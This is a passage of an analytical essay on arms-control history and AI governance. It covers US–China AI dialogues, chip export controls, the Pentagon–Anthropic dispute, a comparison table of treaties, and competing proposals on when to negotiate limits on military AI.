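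In March 2022, weeks before the committee drafting its AI convention first met, the Council of Europe expelled Russia for invading Ukraine. Russia therefore could not hold up the text as it has in Geneva. The convention excludes national defence, as the Council's 1949 statute does, and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. Without those exemptions, Israel and the United States would probably not have signed.

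The two UN bodies also deal only with non-military AI. The panel consists of 40 experts who summarise research, and the dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The General Assembly created both by consensus, but in February 2026 it approved the list of experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against and called the panel an overreach, and Ukraine abstained.

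In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to follow. Biden and Xi signed nothing, and neither country can check whether the other is keeping the promise. The promise also required little of either government, since neither is known to want a computer deciding when to launch its missiles.

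### Washington and Beijing

Biden and Xi had also started talks on AI between their officials, who met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Trump administration revived the subject in 2026. After Trump's visit to Beijing that May, Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford's DigiChina, was less sure what the new channels would achieve.

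On 20 September, Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and American Treasury secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

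Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Their separate announcements are quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" and called the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Beijing promised an exchange "in November 2026" and used the term AI.

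Nobody has explained what would count as an incident, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out at the time in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Some commentators compared the channel to the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963, but the U.S. and Soviet governments had agreed on the cables and terminals for that hotline.

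*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans had proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. They wanted little more than that. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

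Treasury and trade officials run the AI talks alongside the tariff talks, so a dispute over soybeans could interrupt them. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The United States and China also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

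The United States made this agreement while it was at war. The summit was expected to cover the war with Iran as well as AI, according to *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026), a page from the American think tank CSIS. Neither government has publicly linked the two subjects. As in 1972 and 1987, the two signatories were not at war with each other.

### Whether the November exchange took place

Neither government appears to have announced that the exchange took place. On 8 October a reporter asked when it would happen and whether senior officials would attend. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). A month later Bessent said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)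 reported that he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Five days later, in an essay for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next China-U.S. dialogue on AI as set for November and did not report that it had happened. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

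Abiri points out that the channel is used only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

Bessent claimed a larger result from Shenzhen. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. That rule would let a commander order an operation and leave drones to choose the targets. Xinhua did not mention an agreement on military decisions in its report of the meeting. On the day Bessent spoke, American diplomats in Geneva were still opposing binding rules on autonomous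 weapons.

### Calls from Paris and New York

President Macron of France gathered a smaller group for the Paris Call. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Nothing in these promises suggests that a war motivated them.

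On 23 November, two days after the Geneva conference ended, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reported. His request does not bind any government, and he will have left office well before the deadline. Trump had already told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A framework that includes the United States therefore looks unlikely by late 2027.

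### Chips

During the same years the United States has tried to keep China from getting the most advanced chips, which companies need to train and run the strongest models. The war in Ukraine influenced its first broad controls on these sales, which came in October 2022. After Russia invaded that February, the United States and its allies cut off much of Russia's supply of semiconductors. In a September speech, three weeks before the China rules, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the measures against Russia had shown export controls could be a "new strategic asset". He also said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies.

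The United States and China were already rivals before the war in Ukraine, however, and the United States had been restricting sales to the Chinese company Huawei since 2019. Unlike the wartime controls on Russia, the controls on China are aimed at a rival in peacetime, though the war made officials more confident that such controls would work.

Trump has both loosened and tightened the controls. In November 2026 the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, which Bessent called the American chipmaker Nvidia's second tier. He said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chips. But Chinese companies could rent better chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict this, and the new rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting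 GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Shenzhen the same day.

The meeting was still friendly, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip curbs would test the improved relations. The 1972 Moscow summit went ahead despite much worse tensions.

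The controls could do more harm to a future agreement that limits AI itself. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. Chinese officials may therefore suspect that any limit the Americans propose is another way to keep China behind.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the American government refused limits on military AI requested by Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon, including for classified work. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose.

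On 27 February, the day before the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems, and it keeps a company's products out of defence work.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own. He also warned that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted some autonomy in weapons, and called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy. In court, Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements.

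The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that it had no plans to use weapons without human involvement. It objected mainly to a private company deciding how the armed forces operate. The government told the courts that Anthropic might alter or disable its model at a critical moment. Anthropic answered that it could not do this once the model was running on the military's classified systems.

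The government had used two laws, so there were two cases. In March a federal judge in California suspended one designation, and in August the court found it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In the other case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

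The dispute reached a crisis before the first strike of the war with Iran, so the war did not cause it. But the war helped the government in court. In April the appeals judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case, partly because they did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during an active military conflict.

Anthropic was asking for a contractual version of a limit that delegates in Geneva had discussed for more than a decade. A contract does not require consensus among 128 states, but the customer can choose another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the designation, and said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

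### What drove the moves of 2026

These agreements deal with testing models and reporting accidents. They would probably deal with targeting if the war with Iran or the deaths at the Minab school had pushed governments towards them. The understanding that Bessent described comes closest to a response to the war, but he presented it as an achievement of the summit and did not mention Iran.

Concern about AI itself fits the content of the agreements better. ChinaTechNews linked the September agreement to weeks of calls by prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation. That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to the danger surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Bessent also spoke of Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, which an alert channel might help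 with.

The timing probably depended on the diplomatic calendar, because Trump and Xi met in May, September and November and needed results from each meeting. A channel for warnings was easy to agree on because it restricted neither country's companies. The wars came up at the same meetings. In Shenzhen, Trump raised the Strait of Hormuz and Iran's nuclear programme. He, Xi and Putin also discussed the war in Ukraine there, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). But the leaders would have had reason to meet over trade even without the wars.

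## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Each case so far had several causes, so no single case can settle whether war speeds up or stalls agreements, but comparing them helps rule out some explanations. The table adds the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, mentioned only in passing so far, because it limited the weapon that the great powers then valued most. A main negotiator counts as "fighting" if it was in an active war anywhere.

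| Agreement or talks | Shock | Main negotiator fighting? | Usefulness of the weapon | Voting rule | Draft beforehand? | Lag | Who stayed out | Held in the next war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | None | No | Very high | Five powers, each with a veto | American plan | No shock; under 3 months of talks | Soviet Union, Germany | No, lapsed in 1936 |
| Geneva Protocol on gas, 1925 | Ypres, 1915 | Not in a major war | High, according to officers | General agreement | 1922 article | 10 years 2 months | United States until 1975, Japan until 1970 | In Europe, but not in Ethiopia |
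| Partial test ban, 1963 | Cuba, 1962 | No | High, but underground tests stayed legal | Three powers, each with a veto | Yes | 9 months | China, France | Yes |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | None | United States | High, but not in use in Vietnam | Two powers, each with a veto | No | No shock; 30 months of talks | Other nuclear powers | Yes; the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | None | Not when signed | High | Two powers, each with a veto | 1974 outline | No shock | Other nuclear powers | Never ratified; largely observed until 1986 |
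| Weather-weapons ban (ENMOD), 1977 | Press exposure, 1972 | No | Unproven | Consensus | Pell's proposal | About 4½ years | France; China until 2005 | No proven breach |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Halabja, 1988 | No | Low against equipped troops | Consensus | Yes | 4 years 10 months | Egypt, North Korea; Syria until 2013 | No, broken in Syria |
| Mine ban, 1997 | No single one | No | Modest | Two-thirds vote | No agreed text | 11 months from Canada's call | United States, Russia, China, India | Ukraine has used mines; five members left |
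| Cluster munitions ban, 2008 | Lebanon, 2006 | Britain | Modest | Vote possible | No | 21 months | United States, Russia, China, Ukraine | No confirmed use by members; Lithuania left |
| Syrian disarmament, 2013 | Ghouta, 2013 | Syria | High as a means of terror | Two powers, each with a veto | 1993 convention | 24 days | The Syrian rebels had no part in it | No |
| Successor to New START | None | Russia, later the United States | High, but not in use in Ukraine | Two powers, each with a veto | No | No text | China | Nothing to test |
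| Autonomous weapons talks | None of their own | Russia, United States, Israel | High and rising | Consensus | Yes, by 2026 | No treaty after 13 years | Russia and the United States oppose binding rules | Nothing to test |
| US–China AI channel, 2026 | None from war | United States | High, but nothing limited | Two powers, each with a veto | American proposal | No shock | All other states | Too early |

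Across the table, as in Vietnam, governments at war accepted limits almost only on weapons they were not using in that war. Syria is the only one that agreed to give up a weapon it was using, and it then cheated.

### What the lags measure

The four lags that are easiest to quote range from 24 days after Ghouta to ten years after Ypres, with Cuba and Lebanon in between. They don't measure the same thing, so comparing them doesn't show how strongly each shock pushed governments.

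The lags start from different kinds of events. The gas lag starts with the first chlorine attack, while the Lebanon lag starts when the fighting stopped. Counted from the armistice of 1918, the gas lag falls to six years and seven months. The test ban's lag depends on whether one counts from the Cuban missile crisis or the Castle Bravo test, and the cluster munitions ban came 35 years after American aircraft stopped bombing Laos. People calculating a lag naturally pick the event closest to the treaty, which makes treaties seem to follow shocks quickly.

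The cases also end differently. Kerry and Lavrov did not have to write a new treaty, whereas the diplomats of 1925 had only an article to copy from a treaty that had never entered into force.

The lag between a shock and an agreement also means little unless we know how long agreements take without a shock. The mine ban had no single shock, and it took 11 months from Canada's call to a finished text. The cluster munitions ban took 15 months from its first meeting in Oslo, although the war in Lebanon had just ended. On this evidence, a shock may persuade governments to start negotiating, but it doesn't seem to shorten the negotiations.

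### Horror and usefulness

Horror at a weapon's use does not seem to be enough to produce a treaty. The strongest evidence is Laos, where American aircraft dropped roughly 60 times as many bomblets as the highest estimate for Lebanon, and no ban followed. The weapon was the same, so something else must explain the different outcomes, probably the campaign and the sympathetic European governments that existed by 2006. The ban on blinding lasers also counts against horror as the explanation, since it came before any use.

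A weapon's usefulness better explains whether limits on it succeed. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare two earlier studies, by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, and report that both treat a weapon's effectiveness as probably the biggest factor. Scharre and Lamberth agree that it matters most, but weigh it against "perceived horribleness", which includes the injuries a weapon causes and the instability it creates. They think it is too simple to say that states give up only weapons that don't work.

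In the Washington Naval Treaty, five powers agreed to limit their battleships, mainly to escape the cost of building more, even though battleships were the core of every great navy. Britain, which had the largest fleet, accepted equality with the United States.

The usefulness column is also the least reliable in the table. Gas looks weak to a historian writing in 2020, but the experts at Washington thought it too powerful to renounce. Anyone who knows that armies abandoned a weapon will be inclined to rate its usefulness low, and the low rating will then seem to explain the outcome. Ratings also change over time. Finland thought in 2012 that it could manage without anti-personnel mines, but it now wants a million of them.

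Scharre and Lamberth think that agreements hold once fighting starts because soldiers fear reprisal, whatever the rest of the world thinks of them. The gas record fits this well, as does their account of early twentieth-century limits on submarines and aerial bombing, which states observed at first but dropped when they found them impractical in combat.

### Drafts, vetoes and pressure

A prepared text saves time once the key governments want an agreement, but does little before then. The table gives strong evidence that a text helps. Britain and the United States had drafted the partial test ban seven weeks before the Cuban crisis, and Syria joined a convention that was already in force. The autonomous weapons talks are the strongest counterexample. Their chair had a draft by March 2026, within weeks of the missile strike on the school in Minab. Almost nine months after the strike, about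 as long as it took to get from the Cuban crisis to the test ban, governments had agreed only to keep drafting. Khrushchev had likewise turned down versions of the partial test ban since 1959.

The mine and cluster munitions treaties were both quick and strict, which suggests those talks would have gone better without a veto. But a vote that gets a treaty past a great power's objections can't make that power join. The strictest treaty in the table, the Chemical Weapons Convention, has inspectors, and the United States, Russia and China all belong to it. It came out of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also decides by consensus. Consensus worked there because the Cold War was ending and neither superpower still wanted to block the text.

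Pressure from great powers explains Versailles and the Syrian deal, which were both fast and which the weaker party evaded in both cases. The mine ban is the clearest case against this explanation, since the Oslo conference adopted the text without the exceptions the United States wanted.

### Inspectors and the Uppsala data

The test ban is good evidence that verification matters, because the superpowers signed only after excluding the one kind of test they could not check from a distance. But the 1972 biological weapons ban has no inspectors, although such weapons are among the easiest to hide. States evidently sign agreements they cannot check, at least when they don't much want the weapon or don't intend to comply.

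Among the 128 agreements that Wan and colleagues studied, which come from a database at Uppsala University in Sweden, those without any oversight form the largest of four groups. In the group with the strongest oversight, an independent body has the right to inspect. In one of the other two, states report on themselves, and in the other, members can only raise complaints.

They also found that governments made 17 new agreements with independent checks in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, failed despite its thorough inspections.

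Wan and colleagues think such agreements need trust between rivals when both feel very vulnerable, and that this combination ended as post-Soviet optimism faded. Their explanation is plausible, but they developed it during a two-day research event and did not test it against others. The war in Ukraine cannot have caused the shortage of agreements, which began two decades before the full-scale invasion.

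The numbers also depend on what one counts. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification since the Second World War, and only two major ones outside the nuclear field: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. This total for some 75 years is smaller than Uppsala's for its busiest few decades, presumably because Uppsala includes smaller agreements. Vaynman's count goes back to 1713 and is larger than Uppsala's.

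### Agreements between enemies

The Uppsala database mixes agreements between rivals with treaties that almost any state can join. Lippert's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (2025), covers only agreements between rivals. He identifies 37 in Europe between 1919 and 2015 that limited conventional forces or kept them out of a certain area. He leaves out purely nuclear agreements and the mine and cluster munitions treaties, which aim to reduce suffering rather than fix the balance between enemies.

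Lippert finds that these agreements almost always come in peacetime or after a conflict. He also rates each period by how the leading states saw the world at the time. Twenty-nine of the 37 agreements come from periods he calls optimistic, such as 1919 to 1932 and 1987 to 2001, and eight from negative ones, which include most of the Cold War. The negative periods were also much longer, about 59 years against 34, so rivals signed nearly one agreement a year in optimistic periods and about one every seven years in negative ones.

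This is the best evidence available that hostility discourages agreements, but it has two weaknesses. Eleven of the 37 agreements are peace settlements after the two world wars, whose terms the victors largely set. And a scholar who already knows that governments signed many treaties in a period may be more inclined to call that period optimistic. Lippert does not list 1940 to 1943 as a period, and groups the one agreement recorded from those years, the treaty that ended the Soviet invasion of Finland in March 1940, with the peace settlements of the later 1940s.

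He mainly asks when the stronger side gives up some of its advantage, and finds that it usually doesn't. After grouping the peace treaties, he has 29 cases, and the military balance stayed the same in 22 of them. In five of the seven exceptions, the stronger side was short of money. No agreement made the weaker side the stronger one.

Lippert also built a model to predict these outcomes from three conditions: a shortage of money, a stable world order and a dangerous military balance. It gets 23 of the 29 cases right, only one more than guessing "no change" every time would. The model is most convincing where all three conditions were present, because the balance changed in all four of those cases, which include the Washington Naval Treaty and the INF Treaty.

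The finding that agreements mostly preserve the existing balance suggests why an active war makes them harder to reach. While armies are still advancing or hoping to, the enemies have no settled balance to preserve. Lippert attributes the failure to agree on a ceasefire in Ukraine largely to both sides believing they could win.

He is more optimistic about how long agreements last. Many agreements between rivals do not apply when the rivals go to war with each other, so war does not necessarily break them. Armies moved into the demilitarised islands of Åland and Spitsbergen during the Second World War, as the treaties allowed, and left afterwards. The Montreux Convention of 1936, which regulates warships passing through the Turkish straits, has worked throughout the war in Ukraine. Turkey controls the straits and isn't fighting, so it can enforce the rules on both sides.

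The Uppsala study and Lippert's thesis both count only agreements that governments made, and neither measures whether war makes an agreement more or less likely. Neither records shocks or lags, or whether a signatory was fighting someone else at the time.

### The agreements nobody signed

A list of signed agreements that leaves out failed attempts can't show whether war helps or hinders agreement, because very different success rates can produce the same list. Suppose governments signed ten arms agreements in some period, four of them while a negotiating government was at war. If they made 40 attempts in wartime and ten in peacetime, 10 percent of the wartime attempts succeeded and 60 percent of the peacetime ones, and war looks like a serious obstacle. If they made five attempts in wartime and 60 in peacetime, the rates are 80 and 10 percent, and war looks like a great help.

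Lippert deliberately excludes proposals because, he points out, any two rivals could in principle have made an agreement at any time, so the number of agreements that didn't happen is almost infinite. This is a fair reason for a thesis about the content of agreements, but it leaves open whether war speeds them up or stalls them.

The table includes only failures that left a record. We know about the Red Cross's 1918 appeal against gas because it was public. If a foreign minister considered proposing a limit during a war and decided it was hopeless, historians may never find out. The table may therefore undercount wars that prevented agreements relative to wars that prompted them.

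The cases are also few. Six explanations that each either apply or don't can combine in 64 ways, and 13 rows can cover only a fraction of them, so several theories will fit equally well. And the cases are related. The Geneva Protocol copied the 1922 article, the Chemical Weapons Convention filled the Protocol's gaps, and Syria joined that convention. The organisers of the cluster munitions ban borrowed their method from the mine ban, and campaigners now want to use it for autonomous weapons. If the gas taboo began partly by luck, as Price and Tannenwald argue, the same luck affects three rows.

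Failed arms control may also help cause wars. Lippert argues that the collapse of conventional arms control was one of the main reasons Putin decided to invade Ukraine in 2022, after NATO and the United States had largely rejected his proposals for new limits. I am cautious about this claim because, by Lippert's own account, those proposals would have restricted NATO far more than Russia, and Putin may have expected a refusal. But if failed talks sometimes lead to wars, finding few agreements around wars does not prove that the wars prevented them.

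### What a better study would count

A better study would start from attempts to reach an agreement. Kreps compiled a dataset of agreements proposed since 1945 in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, with signature dates for those that were signed. For each year a proposal was open, researchers could record whether it became an agreed text, then compare years when a negotiator was at war with years when none was. They would need to separate wars between the negotiators from wars against others, because the two probably have different effects.

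Even a list of proposals would miss the weapons that nobody tried to limit. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) describes a dataset that tracks when every state adopted each of 31 military technologies, from small arms to ballistic missiles. A study could start with these technologies and check which ones anyone ever proposed to limit.

Some of the remaining work is under way in Uppsala, where the project behind the agreements database is also developing data on negotiations, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*. Magnus Öberg, who leads the group that built the database, also directs the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records wars. Combining the agreements data with the war data would be an obvious next step.

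Researchers would have to rate each weapon's usefulness from documents written before anyone knew the outcome, to avoid the hindsight that biases the column in the table. They should also look for talks that an unrelated war interrupted and compare them with similar talks held in peacetime. The autonomous weapons talks come close to this, since the GGE was already deadlocked when Russia invaded Ukraine and did not cause the invasion.

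The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a large-scale war against each other, so no dataset could show how they would have negotiated during one. Almost all the evidence on wartime bargaining between enemies of that size comes from the two world wars.

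## When to negotiate on AI: the competing proposals

People who want limits on AI have to decide when to push for them without knowing how great powers would bargain while at war with each other, so each camp argues from its favourite older case. How useful those cases are depends on how closely AI resembles gas, mines and warheads. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, reports that some analysts welcome nuclear comparisons while others think they distract from what is new about AI.

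### How AI differs from earlier weapons

AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a landmine. Scharre and Lamberth say a rule of "no AI" in war would be like a rule of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. They expect armies to use much of it for jobs such as sorting images and predicting when an engine will need repair. But states have limited particular products of industry, including gas and exploding bullets, and Scharre and Lamberth think they could limit particular uses of AI in the same way.

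AI is also mostly software, which is hard to see or count. Even if inspectors found no forbidden program in a weapon, a government could install one as soon as they left. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had the easier task of telling apart two Soviet missiles that looked alike, only one of which the treaty banned, and they did it with an instrument that measured neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nobody has such an instrument for AI. Interpretability, the research into what a neural network is computing, is not yet good enough to settle an argument among experts, let alone between governments.

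Training the largest models is easier to observe because it takes thousands of advanced chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Daley thinks an agreement could require the owners of these sites to hand over logs of how they used the chips.

Another difference is that AI gains new capabilities every few months, while in the Cold War a new one generally took about ten years to reach the battlefield, according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*. Several generations of models would come out during a negotiation as long as SALT I, which took 30 months.

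Finally, private companies are building AI, unlike the atomic bomb, which governments built. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that nuclear research was secret and state-funded in its early decades. By contrast, much AI research is public, and businesses worldwide already use the results. A government can bind its companies by law, but this is much easier if they cooperate. The American chemical industry helped block Senate ratification of the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, but its main trade association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s.

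These differences matter most in wartime. A country that has destroyed its mines needs years to replace them, but an army with thousands of drones could perhaps let its drones choose their own targets through a software update in the middle of a war, without outsiders noticing. Limits on weapons that a country at war is not using have been the easiest to get in the past, but they would therefore be less secure for AI.

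### Before armies depend on it

Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, wants rules before armies adopt the technology widely. If governments wait, he told Reuters in March, "it almost gets to a stage where you're too late" (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). The Red Cross also thinks a treaty is urgent, and Pope Leo wants limits before the weapons become too common to regulate easily, as ABC News reported.

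The best precedent for early action is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. No army relied on these weapons, and no general's career depended on them. The ban also restricted armies little, because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

But early rules can go badly wrong. The delegates of 1899 failed to foresee that an army would release gas from cylinders. They also banned expanding bullets, which police forces later adopted as standard equipment. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an early ban should describe what a weapon is meant to do, as the laser ban does, and leave out technical details that will soon be obsolete.

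Better wording would not have solved the deeper problem with the gas ban, that delegates accepted it partly because they did not expect it to matter. Governments that give up a weapon they think unimportant may change their minds when a war shows otherwise. This is a serious objection to relying on an early ban alone, but bans sought after armies have built their plans around a weapon have a worse record.

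### Texts and inspections ready in advance

Others propose doing the preparatory work now, so that governments have something to sign when an opening comes. They can point to the draft test ban that was on the table seven weeks before the Cuban missile crisis. The history of missile defence also suggests that refusals are not final. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to give up such defences. Kosygin replied angrily that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral", but the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty five years later.

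Maas argued in a 2019 article, one of the earlier attempts to apply nuclear history to military AI, that organised communities of experts can do much to bring about arms control. Daley's example is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades from 1976 developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions. Its work continued through the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and negotiators built its methods into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests.

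Daley wants government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists to do something similar for AI, but in short cycles and perhaps unofficially at first. They would test what a monitoring system can detect, how quickly it gives warning and what else it reveals. He worries about a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying restricts what the monitors can see, so the other side doubts its compliance. Opponents of the deal in the doubting country then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis makes this worse in one respect, since it also lets the monitors deduce more from the data they receive.

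Daley's main remedy is to design the monitoring so that the inspected country can check what the other side has collected and kept. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six small tasks, but Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. He also wants experts to test possible ways of cheating before negotiations begin, so that opponents of an agreement cannot raise a new technical scare each time one is close, as they did with the idea of muffling a bomb in a huge cavity.

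The main weakness of this approach is that preparation doesn't make governments want a deal. The 1996 treaty has good monitoring but still has not entered into force. Daley acknowledges this: "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

Work on AI will also go out of date faster than work on earthquakes did. A model can now gain abilities by computing for longer when it answers a question, without a new training run, so a system that monitors only training could miss those gains. This is a reason to keep revising the work, but it also makes saving a finished text for the next crisis less attractive.

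### Leaving Geneva

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) recommends negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons the way the bans on landmines and cluster munitions were negotiated. It criticizes the Geneva talks partly because their members share no common purpose. At the talks in July 2022, Russia praised autonomous weapons because, unlike soldiers, they cannot panic. Cuba replied that the human ability to panic might be a good thing. Delegations that disagree about whether a weapon is bad are unlikely to agree on how to limit it.

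In 2026, Wan and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the cluster munitions ban. They want a coalition to act before autonomous weapons become so central to military planning that no state can accept limits. They concede that the main military powers stayed out of that ban, but argue that it gave the weapon's users a bad reputation they did not have before.

Human Rights Watch adds a third model, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states negotiated through the UN General Assembly. It is the least encouraging of the three, because no country with nuclear weapons has joined. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, doubts that a ban could be considered successful if the states that make or use the weapon don't join.

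Stigma may also be weaker for autonomous weapons than it was for mines, because it is harder to show which weapon did the harm. A coalition treaty would still be worth having for the states that joined and could set a standard that others follow later. In den Bosch, however, treats a breakaway treaty as a risk of failure in Geneva. Now that the Geneva group has a mandate to draft until 2028, many governments will probably want to see what it produces first. Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for the nuclear ban and now runs the advocacy group Lex International, said the governments were "pushing the can down the road".

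### Small steps between rivals

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum in which the two governments would agree on definitions, share information about AI risks, notify each other of incidents and review them afterwards. They want it in place before a crisis makes it necessary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that the two governments need a habit of talking. Fujimoto and Benz think the time for AI arms control "may not be now", because governments are still working out what they want from the technology, and suggest building confidence through openness instead of limits. An essay in Lawfare supports a hotline for when prevention fails.

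The precedent is the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963. The two governments used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks, and in 1983 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called it "invaluable in major crises". They first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when they backed opposing sides, so a war between other countries was a good reason to have the line.

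The history of such channels between Washington and Beijing is much less encouraging. They set up a presidential phone link in 1998, but calls went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left a defence ministry line unused during the dispute over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Calls on that line require 48 hours' notice, and an AI incident could be over by then.

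Godek and Elmgren base their proposal on a 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss encounters at sea. China cancelled those meetings in August 2022, and they resumed only in 2024. Crisis Group still credits the agreement and the phone lines with helping to keep relations stable, and notes that there has been no major incident since 2001. It adds that the two governments want different things from these arrangements, which has limited how well they work.

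The new AI channel may work better for dangers that neither government caused, such as a criminal group using a stolen model. It will be least reliable when each government suspects the other. According to *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026), the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though the Chinese statement gave few details.

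### The case against hurrying

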